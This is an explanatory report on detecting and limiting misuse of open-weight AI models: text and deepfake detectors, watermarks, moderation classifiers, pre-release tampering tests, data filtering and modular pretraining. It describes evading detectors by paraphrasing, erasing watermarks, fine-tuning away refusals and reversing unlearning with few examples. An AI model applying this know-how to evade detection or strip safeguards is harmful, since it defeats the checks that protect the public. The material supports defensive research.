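The GPT-2 and Grover detectors learned from thousands of examples of machine-written text, but a detector called Binoculars needs none. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) built it from Falcon-7B, a small open-weight language model, and a version of the same model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

The method starts from perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If the actual next token had probability *p*, its surprisal is −log *p*, which is small for an expected token and large for an unlikely one. The text's log-perplexity is the average surprisal of its tokens. Language models mostly write text that other language models predict well, so a low log-perplexity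 suggests that a machine wrote the text.

Perplexity alone fails to identify machine-written text when the prompt was strange. Hans and colleagues give the example of a passage GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. A detector has no access to the prompt, and without it a capybara astrophysicist is so unlikely that the passage looks human-written.

Binoculars corrects for this with a second quantity, cross-perplexity. One model, the observer, again measures surprise, but this time at the words that the other model, the performer, would expect at each point in the text. If *A* stands for the observer's probabilities, *B* for the performer's, and *L* for the number of tokens, then:

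- log-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × the sum, over all positions, of log *A*(actual token)
- log-cross-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × the sum, over all positions and all possible tokens, of *B*(token) × log *A*(token)
- Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

A strange subject raises both quantities, so it largely cancels out of the ratio.

Suppose a text begins "The dog chased the" and only three words could follow:

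| Next word | Observer's probability | Performer's probability | Observer's surprise | Score if the text uses this word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| ball | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| postman | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.72 |

The log-cross-perplexity is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.94, and each word's score is its surprise divided by that number. One word is too little evidence, so the program averages over the whole passage and labels it machine-written if the score is below 0.901. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, higher than the average for either human or machine text. But its score was 0.73, which implies a log-cross-perplexity of about 3.0, so the passage was less surprising than would be expected of machine text on that subject.

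A program that chose words in exact proportion to the performer's probabilities would score about 1 on average, roughly the same as the average Hans and colleagues found for people. The method therefore relies on chatbots favouring likely words more strongly than such a program would.

On news, stories and student essays, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from a model, that would mean about 90 correct flags and one false one, a large improvement on the GPT-2 detector. Binoculars also correctly classified 99.67% of essays by learners of English, whereas earlier research had found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged about half or more of such essays. It often missed machine text in languages that Falcon handled poorly, such as Urdu, and it labelled the US Constitution as machine-written because language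 models have largely memorised it.

Hans and colleagues did not test people who were trying to avoid detection. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested what happens when a model rewrites a text. They took 1,800 human texts and had four small open models write new texts, rewrite their own texts, and rewrite the human ones. They set each detector to flag 1% of human writing by mistake:

| Text | Share that Binoculars caught |
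| --- | --- |
| Written by a model | 93.5% |
| Written by a model, then rewritten by the same model | 83.0% |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by a model | 15.1% |

The lowest figure isn't always a failure, since a teacher may not want to accuse a student who asked a chatbot to tidy up her own essay. But a spammer can also copy human-written articles and have a model reword them.

Thorough rewriting helps machine text evade detectors more than light rewriting does. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small model to make ChatGPT's answers sound more human. Light rewriting left them at least as easy to recognise, perhaps because the second model added habits of its own. A second, heavier round cut the most susceptible detector's catch rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. Results also vary with the test material. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested Binoculars on a sample from RAID, a benchmark that includes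 many texts altered to fool detectors. Binoculars got an AUC of 0.74, where AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, and guessing gives 0.5.

False alarms are now rare among the best trained detectors. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports testing four detectors on 10,000 web pages from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Three flagged none, and the fourth, IdeaLens itself, flagged one (0.01%). IdeaLens lost more accuracy to paraphrasing than to any other kind of evasion. A platform can therefore look for careless bulk posting without accusing many human writers, but it will miss some people who disguise their generated text.

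### Pictures from thousands of generators

Image detectors tend to work well on the generators in their training data and badly on others. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) suspected that researchers had trained detectors on too few generators. They wrote a program that downloaded text-to-image models from Hugging Face, starting with the most popular, and made about 400 pictures with each. This produced 1.9 million pictures from 4,763 models, many of them variants of Stable Diffusion. They added 774,000 pictures from 19 hand-picked models with more varied designs, and kept 21 other models for testing. Only 11 of the test models were commercial, so at least 99% of the 4,803 generators were open.

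To measure the effect of variety, the researchers kept the number of generated training pictures at 100,000 and varied only the number of generators that made them, from 3 to 3,333. Performance on other models rose steadily, even on those with a completely different design from the training generators, and began to level off after about 1,000 generators. In a second comparison, detectors trained on 1,000 randomly chosen models beat detectors trained on the ten most popular ones, whatever the number of pictures. This suggests that the thousands of hobbyist variants differed from one another in ways that were useful for training detectors.

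Their best detector was right 89.2% of the time on pictures from the 21 unseen models. It was trained on pictures that had been randomly compressed, cropped and rotated, which made it less sensitive to such changes than older detectors. On the same test, a detector trained on an earlier collection of pictures from 140 generators scored 56.2%, while one trained on pictures from eight generators scored 81.8%. The set from eight generators had ten times as many pictures as the set from 140, so accuracy depends on more than the number of generators.

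Variety in the design of the generators used for training may matter as much as their number. When tested on pictures from commercial generators, a detector trained only on pictures from the 19 hand-picked models did about as well as one trained on pictures from the 4,763 Hugging Face models, with fewer than half as many training pictures. Training on both groups worked best.

Park and Owens did not intend anyone to use detectors trained on their collection directly on real cases. They said the error rates were still too high for many critical uses, and that a mistake could mean accusing someone of faking a picture or certifying a fake as real.

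### Fakes that people actually shared

Laboratory tests usually use images, audio and video that researchers made for the purpose. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that social media users, journalists and others flagged as suspicious during 2024. Much of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. The researchers labelled each item real or fake by finding its original source and looking for signs of manipulation.

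They ran three open detectors for each medium, retrained them on 60% of the new material, and also tested commercial services. The first two columns of figures average the three detectors' results:

| Medium | Average AUC in the detectors' original tests | Average AUC on circulating material | Best accuracy after retraining | Best commercial accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
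| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though their results for individual video detectors imply a fall of about 41%. Either way, the open detectors performed close to chance. The test was harder than everyday moderation because people mostly submitted things they could not judge themselves. The commercial audio result somewhat overstates accuracy because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some recordings.

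The gains from retraining suggest that much of the problem was outdated training data. An organisation with fresh examples could bring an open video or audio detector close to the commercial ones. However, the remaining weaknesses are easy to exploit. Background music cut the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18%, and fakes already commonly include it.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that academic and government detectors did relatively poorly on political deepfakes shared since 2018. Later tests have mostly used output from new generators instead of circulating fakes, and their results for images and video are no more encouraging.

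Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested twenty image detectors on ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. For each generator, they considered only detectors that already existed when it came out. The best accuracy fell from 99.5% on the 2022 generators to 76% on those from 2026, and most detectors were close to guessing on the newest ones. Slight pixel changes designed to fool a detector brought all twenty below 2%.

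*LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.42 and 0.62 for twelve image detectors on a 2026 benchmark. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real images, none caught more than 3.8% of the fakes. Users who can pay have better options. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. Five commercial services had the best typical results, followed by general-purpose AI models that can read images. Most of the 24 open detectors did worse, although the best of them were competitive with the general-purpose models. The set included only 21 real images, so small differences between detectors mean little.

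In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 video clips of real wars, disasters and other emergencies. They gave the first frame of each to nine generators, four open and five closed, to make up what happened next. Seven conventional detectors performed near chance on the results, with average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.57 depending on the generator. When the researchers simulated the effects of sharing the clips on social media, the share of fakes caught by a group of AI models fine-tuned to detect them dropped from 46.0% to 1.4%.

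Human reviewers in the same study recognised 68.6% of the videos from open generators as generated, but only 52.9% of those from closed ones. Defenders who train detectors only on videos from open generators may therefore be using fakes that are easier to spot.

Voice detection has held up best, at least in controlled tests. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that a detector was right 95.5% of the time in 2021 and 94.5% in 2026. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on two newer kinds of speech model. One kind, which now includes most open voice models, generates speech piece by piece, much as a language model generates words. Human listeners recognised fakes about as well as they had five years earlier, but they accepted only 64.1% of real recordings as real, down from 72.7%. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned of this distrust, and a better detector would not necessarily reduce it.

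### Watermarks on a model that someone else runs

A watermark could avoid the guesswork because the generator would mark everything it made. In 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to develop watermarks or similar marks for generated sound and pictures.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens. At each step of generation, a program uses a secret key to choose, for example, half of all tokens and makes them slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In a 200-token passage, ordinary writing would contain about 100. A passage with 130 almost certainly came from the watermarked model, since the odds of that by chance are below one in 10,000.

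A company running a closed service applies this rule on its own computers, so customers cannot turn it off. Someone who has downloaded the weights chooses the program that picks each token and can leave the rule out. Tse and colleagues list the lack of enforceable labels among the misuse risks of open weights. Labels attached to a file are also unreliable, because ordinary editing and uploading often remove them.

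Researchers have tried to train a watermark into a model's weights, so that its text carries the pattern however people run it. They usually train a model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself, but it learns only part of the pattern. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the model and the pattern together so that the model could learn the pattern. They also trained the model to keep the watermark through the weight changes most likely to erase it. Their detector recognised 92% of watermarked texts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

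Fine-tuning still weakened the watermark. The detector caught 70% of texts after 300 steps of further training and 37% after 1,500 steps, even though the researchers now allowed a 5% false alarm rate. With the best earlier methods, the figures were 48% and 23%. A hobbyist could weaken the watermark unintentionally through ordinary fine-tuning, and a misuser who knows about it has even more reason to fine-tune.

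Other teams report progress on text quality and robustness in tests of their own methods. *Can you Finetune your Binoculars?* (2025) found no general drop in scores on standard ability tests after adding a watermark. *MarkTune* (2025) describes a method that performs nearly as well as watermarks added while the text is generated. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds a watermark into the model's last layer, which turns its calculations into words, and reports better resistance to paraphrasing and fine-tuning than earlier methods.

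Even a permanent watermark would have limits. In Xue and colleagues' design, the developer keeps the detector private, so a newspaper or a school would have to ask the developer to check a text. Publishing the detector would help them, but it would also let someone misusing the model keep rewriting a text until the watermark disappeared. Because many unmarked models are in circulation, a missing watermark does not show who wrote a text. Like staged release, watermarking is a norm that one developer with a suitable model can undermine.

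### Classifiers that screen requests and posts

A moderation classifier judges whether content breaks a rule, regardless of whether a person or a machine made it. In December 2023 Meta published Llama Guard, a small version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for moderation. Given a conversation and a list of rules about forbidden subjects, it checks whether the user's request or the chatbot's answer breaks any of them. A business that runs an open-weight chatbot can use Llama Guard to replace some of the filters that come with a closed service.

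OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, lets a platform write its moderation policy in ordinary language. The model reads the policy with each post and explains its decision. A gaming forum could ban posts that sell cheating software and change the rule the next day without retraining the model. The model uses far more computing power than a small classifier, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could be more accurate.

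OpenAI developed the model with ROOST, a non-profit that started in February 2025 to give online platforms free safety tools. ROOST's supporters include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. It also offers software for managing rules and reviewing flagged posts. A classifier is of little use without such software, because someone has to collect the posts, decide which flags are right, and act on them.

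In 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size. A smaller model costs less to run, which matters if a platform is to screen every message.

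The likely users of these classifiers are chatbot companies and platforms that handle users' posts. Small platforms without safety staff probably have the most to gain, since large ones can build their own systems. There is little public evidence about how many companies and platforms use the classifiers or how much abuse they prevent, and download counts would not measure either.

People who make abusive material on their own computers can run the model without a safety classifier, but a platform that uses one may still catch what they post. As with the GPT-2 detector, they can first test their posts against their own copy of the classifier. A platform can make this somewhat harder by writing its own policy for the classifier and keeping that policy private.

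### Whether defenders needed the weights

Detectors such as Park and Owens's can be trained on a model's pictures without its weights, so a company could supply pictures from a closed model, much as OpenAI published GPT-2's texts before its weights. Nobody could have supplied pictures from 4,763 models this way, but most of those models exist only because developers published the originals for others to modify. Open release provided both the training material and much of the variety that detectors must handle. The success of the 19 hand-picked models suggests that controlled access to a few dozen different generators might have achieved a good part of the result.

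Binoculars needs the probability of every possible token from two related models that divide text into tokens in the same way. Commercial services usually give customers only the text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A special service for researchers could provide all the probabilities, but it would be less practical for a school or a small forum, which would have to send every document to the supplier and find a new detector if the supplier withdrew one of the models. Open weights are therefore an advantage here, but the models did not need to be near-frontier. Binoculars used Falcon-7B, which was far less capable than GPT-4, and still recognised nearly 90% of GPT-4's texts in one test.

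A newer method by Hashmi and colleagues makes a stronger case for releasing capable models. It tries to identify pictures that known generators cannot reproduce, rather than prove that a picture is fake. The program runs an image generator backwards to find the random noise from which it could have made the picture, then runs it forwards again to produce a copy. If the copy closely matches the original, anyone with that generator could have made the picture, so the program gives no verdict. If no generator produces a close match, the program certifies the picture as authentic with respect to those generators only. The researchers set the threshold for a match so that the program would wrongly certify at most 1% of generated pictures.

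The test requires the weights of each generator, and a certificate means little unless the test covers the most capable generators. Hashmi and colleagues assume that those generators are public. If a closed generator is better, its pictures could pass, and its developer would have to run the test or give someone else the access to do so.

The same study shows how further releases weaken the defence. Of 3,000 pictures from Reddit, a generator from 2022 could not reproduce 1,116, while individual generators from 2024 could not reproduce 55 to 79, so the share that the method could certify fell from 37.2% to at most 2.6%. Keeping the 2024 weights private would not have prevented this drop if people could still make such pictures through a service, but it would have limited who could make them unobserved.

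Moderation raises a different problem because platforms have to use the tools every day, not just study them. OpenAI already offered a closed moderation service when these open classifiers appeared, so platforms could screen posts without downloading model weights. Running a classifier locally lets them keep private messages on their own computers, write their own rules and stay on the same version. Those are good reasons to publish a classifier, but a company can do that without publishing its best general model at the same time. Llama Guard and Shieldstral, for example, are both small. A policy-reading classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard does benefit from a more capable base model, but if that model had been released some months later, platforms would only have had to wait for an improvement on the classifiers they already had.

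## Testing and hardening weights before release, 2025 to 2026

Detectors and moderation classifiers work after a model is released, but a developer can also act beforehand by testing how the weights could be misused and building in safeguards that still work after the weights are downloaded. Both measures became more urgent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Özcan and colleagues describe R1 as comparable to a closed model that OpenAI announced at about the same time. New closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic surpassed R1 within months, and an update to R1 then nearly matched them.

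R1 gave both outside safety researchers and misusers access to a near-frontier model. Tse and colleagues note that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone can get past a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues found that DeepSeek's technical report mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard they looked for: careful choice of training data, training to resist tampering, tests of tampering, staged release, and ways of tracing copies. DeepSeek may have done more than it reported, but outsiders had no way to tell.

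### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can change. So before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, they fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and the company used the results in deciding whether to publish.

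They imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its abilities, much as others had found with Llama 2. Then they trained it separately for biology and for hacking.

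The biology and hacking training both used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good attempts. For biology, the model had a web browser and trained on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. For hacking, it trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a practice program to find hidden text.

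The researchers compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with three open models, R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwritten know-how about biological threats | One point higher | About equal to the best |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher |
| Written answers on creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
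| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above R1, the only one tested |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not tested |
| Breaking into simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not tested |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored no better than o3 and only slightly better than open models, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little risk.

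Training the model on hacking tasks barely improved its performance. It already complied with these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

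The team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the test understates what attackers could already do and makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. But the training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model than the test showed. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon.

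For the biology comparison with o3, Wallace and colleagues used a version that does not refuse, to represent what an attacker could get by tricking the public service. But OpenAI can monitor that service, so an open model with the same scores as o3 is riskier.

The comparison with open models avoids this problem, but its baseline included R1, so a release whose developer had reported no tampering tests helped to justify the next one. Wallace and colleagues recognised that small increases can add up across releases and wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk. They expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued.

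### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards added later have to suppress knowledge the model already has. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly from EleutherAI and AISI, tested whether a developer could instead keep the model from learning it. They reasoned that an attacker would then have to teach the model the subject from scratch, which should take much more work than undoing a refusal.

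The training data went through up to two stages of filtering. A program first checked every document against a list of terms associated with biological threats. More than 90% of documents passed because they contained fewer than two of the terms. The strict version of the filter discarded all the others. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage of training it used a small classifier to keep harmless documents, so it discarded about 5% of that stage's documents instead of 9%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

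O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They measured dangerous knowledge with questions on related but harmless biology. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

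The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models largely withstood this, resisting more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid the best of those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

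This is a strong result compared with earlier methods, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, or roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get, and cite a cost of over $200,000 for the research datasets and tests they used. That figure is only a loose guide to an attacker's costs, because an attacker would not need the tests.

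Filtering also cannot stop a user from giving the model the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, mostly prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. How much this matters depends on the user, because an expert who has found the right paper may not need a model to explain it, while a novice might.

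Filtering also does not seem to work against behaviour that needs no specialist knowledge, such as writing abuse. Casper and colleagues add that it may be hard to apply where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, such as in hacking and computer defence. A model that has never read about software flaws would be of little use to a security team.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The two results are compatible because a model can learn a subject from half the documents, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of them. However, their models were small and less capable than other open models of the same size, so the finding may not carry over fully to near-frontier models.

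The researchers also tried teaching models false facts about biological threats. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false texts still made them more familiar with the subject.

### Why claims of tamper resistance weakened

Many researchers had hoped to add protection after the main training, which would take much less compute than retraining from scratch. Some used "unlearning" methods, which try to erase a subject from a finished model. Others simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted the weights so that such fine-tuning would fail.

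The developers of these methods often reported that their safeguards withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attacked the same kinds of safeguard, even the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that attackers can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 examples, and Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject were enough.

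Part of the reason is how the inventors tested their methods. A defence that withstands one method of fine-tuning can fail against another, or against the same method when the attacker changes only the size of each adjustment to the weights. An inventor who tries a few of the many possible attacks can easily miss the one that works. Some defences lasted longer, but they usually reduced the model's general knowledge and fluency.

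Another, deeper reason is probably that training a finished model to avoid a subject mostly suppresses what it knows, so a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. This would explain why ten unrelated examples can be enough, and why filtering works better.

*Deep Ignorance* should be treated with the same suspicion, because the researchers ran the attacks on their own models. They tried to make the attacks strong and used more fine-tuning than the earlier studies they compared, but they accept that other attacks would probably recover more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says researchers still do not know how to rigorously estimate the worst-case behaviour of open models under realistic tampering.

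### Modules that a developer can delete

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a company that wanted to offer advanced virology only to a vetted laboratory would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at the company AE Studio working with Anthropic, describes a way to get both versions from one training run. The researchers add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and try to confine what the model learns about that subject to its module.

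When the model trains on a virology paper, its general weights and the virology module together predict the next word. Training always updates the module based on the errors, but updates the general weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On ordinary text, training always updates the general weights and sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model works well with or without it. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from the virology papers.

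The researchers measured how much knowledge remained by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A model scores 0.5 if it predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training, and 1 if it has lost nothing.

Researchers first trained a small model on children's stories and gave four of the 48 topics their own modules. With a topic's module in place, the model scored 0.95 on that topic, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. It matched five models trained on separately filtered data, at about a fifth of the training cost.

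The method also did better than filtering in the more realistic case where some labels are missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, and the filtered models scored 0.85. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers into the training data, but a module that has begun to specialise in virology apparently absorbs much of what the model learns from them.

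Even so, a model that scores 0.60 is far from ignorant. Part of any such score reflects general knowledge of language, which helps predict any text, and this part matters less in larger models. The gap between kept and removed subjects widened as Roland and colleagues increased the model's size to 5 billion parameters, but they caution that the larger models still knew more about the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than the smaller ones did.

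Their attack was also weak. They fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number used in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help anyone do harm. They had not tried the method on a model trained to follow instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. A simpler approach, training a filtered model and keeping the sensitive knowledge in an add-on, did about as well in the main experiment.

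With either approach, a developer could publish the general model and keep the sensitive part for approved customers. That makes safer release more attractive commercially, because the developer can keep the dangerous ability without publishing it. However, Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any such method to separate abilities that overlap heavily.

### What developers publish

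To find out what developers reported, Casper and colleagues looked at the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025 that had released general models that year. They took the most popular 2025 model from each and read its documentation:

| Developer and model | Choosing training data for safety | Tests of tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | A paragraph | A separate paper |
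| IBM, Granite 3.3 | A section | No mention |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | A paragraph | No mention |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron Nano | A paragraph | No mention |
| Google, Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No mention | No mention |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | No mention | No mention |
| GSAI-ML, LLaDA | No mention | No mention |
| LG AI Research, EXAONE Deep | No mention | No mention |

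None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies. All five American developers wrote something about choosing data for safety, but only one of the four Chinese developers did, and the South Korean company LG did not. The survey recorded how much the developers wrote, not whether their methods worked, and some of the passages on data were about later safety training rather than the main training set. Several developers had also published separate safety classifiers.

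The researchers also checked six image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes. Alibaba and the German company Black Forest Labs wrote a few sentences about choosing data for safety, and the other developers wrote nothing. None of the six models' documentation mentioned tests of tampering, although the misuse of such models was already well known.

None of the ten most-downloaded developers was European. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral, the leading French developer, had published a framework for moderating what users type but no further tests of its models' abilities. Meta, an American company outside the ten, had a broader safety framework but released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against it, which the framework did not require.

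Written policies have spread faster than published tests. Bengio and colleagues report that by November 2025 at least twelve AI companies had frameworks describing how they would test and protect more capable models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. In 2026 Chae and colleagues proposed a checklist to make the documentation of open models more specific. A developer would state whether its tests had confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards, and how much effort that takes.

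The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026 treats worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. Developers would then place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. They would publish a green model, restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one. An ability that would be acceptable in a closed model could put an open model in a higher zone.

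Z.ai took part in this, although the survey had found no safeguards in its documentation a year earlier, and in August 2026 it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for a safety review. But the framework is voluntary and leaves the choice of zone to the developer's overall judgment, with no numerical limit. Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, so a company eager to publish could follow the procedure and still choose the green zone.

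A norm of testing before release had therefore begun to form by late 2026, but there is little evidence that developers follow it. In the October 2025 survey, one developer in ten had published a tampering test. A Chinese developer now endorses such tests in the November 2026 framework, which matters because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, but the framework does not show how many other developers run them.

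### Duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of general-purpose models released under a free and open-source licence from most of the documentation that other developers must supply. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act as adopted presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

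The developer of such a model must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and protect it against cyberattack, even if the weights are open. The last duty mostly matters before release, because afterwards anyone can download the weights. A threshold based on computing power can also miss smaller models that do serious harm, a problem NTIA had already recognised with thresholds based on model size.

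A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Mistral reportedly agreed to sign it. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, so it encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation, and warnings to people who will build on the model.

Someone who modifies a model can take on the developer's duties too, if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that greatly extends an open model's abilities could meet this test. It is less clear that a hobbyist who only removes the refusals would, because this makes the model easier to misuse but leaves its abilities much the same. If the hobbyist uploads the variant anonymously, the authorities may not know whom to hold responsible.

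Other governments had asked for less. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American framework specifically for open-weight models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI covered both open and closed models, but dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. In his July 2026 reply to the open letter, the chief executive of Anthropic argued that testing should be used to determine whether open models add risk, and that it would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them. Without a global agreement, people in Europe can still download a model released elsewhere without testing.

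## Model hosts and user communities under pressure, 2025 to 2026

Many people who want variants of open-weight models get them from a few websites. Testing new models before release does nothing about the variants already on these sites, so in 2025 and 2026 payment companies, journalists and legislators pressured the sites themselves. Researchers had also begun to count what people uploaded, downloaded and asked for. These counts are better evidence of whether builders' norms changed anyone's behaviour than licences or published principles are.

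### Variants made to depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used Civitai's labels to find model variants that depict real people. By the end of 2024, the site held 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times. Uploaders added almost 2,400 of them in December 2024. Uploads had jumped that August, when Black Forest Labs released its Flux image model, which produced better pictures than earlier open models and took few resources to fine-tune. According to online guides, 20 photographs of a person, a powerful home computer and 15 minutes were enough to make a variant.

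"Celebrity" was a loose label, since one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted women and one depicted a man. The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. They found no mention of consent on the pages they examined.

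These numbers do not show how many people made sexual pictures. One download could lead to thousands of pictures or to none. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants also had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had "nude", but Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such words. Some hinted at the purpose in their descriptions instead.

Civitai's rule covered the pictures on the site but not what a variant could produce after someone downloaded it, so an uploader could comply by advertising a variant with clothed pictures. Hugging Face prohibited any content published without the consent of the people it represented. In the hand-labelled sample, 18% of the variants on Civitai and 4% of those on Hugging Face were of identifiable people. Hugging Face's stricter rule may explain part of the difference, but the two sites attract different users, and the researchers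 selected variants slightly differently on each. Hugging Face still hosted almost 200 variants that probably broke its rule.

Civitai did enforce its ban on realistic depictions of children. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants made to generate such images, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM. It could probably have restricted variants depicting adults too, since just 2,804 accounts had uploaded all the "Celebrity" variants, and one account had uploaded 975 of them.

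### A few models behind most sexual video

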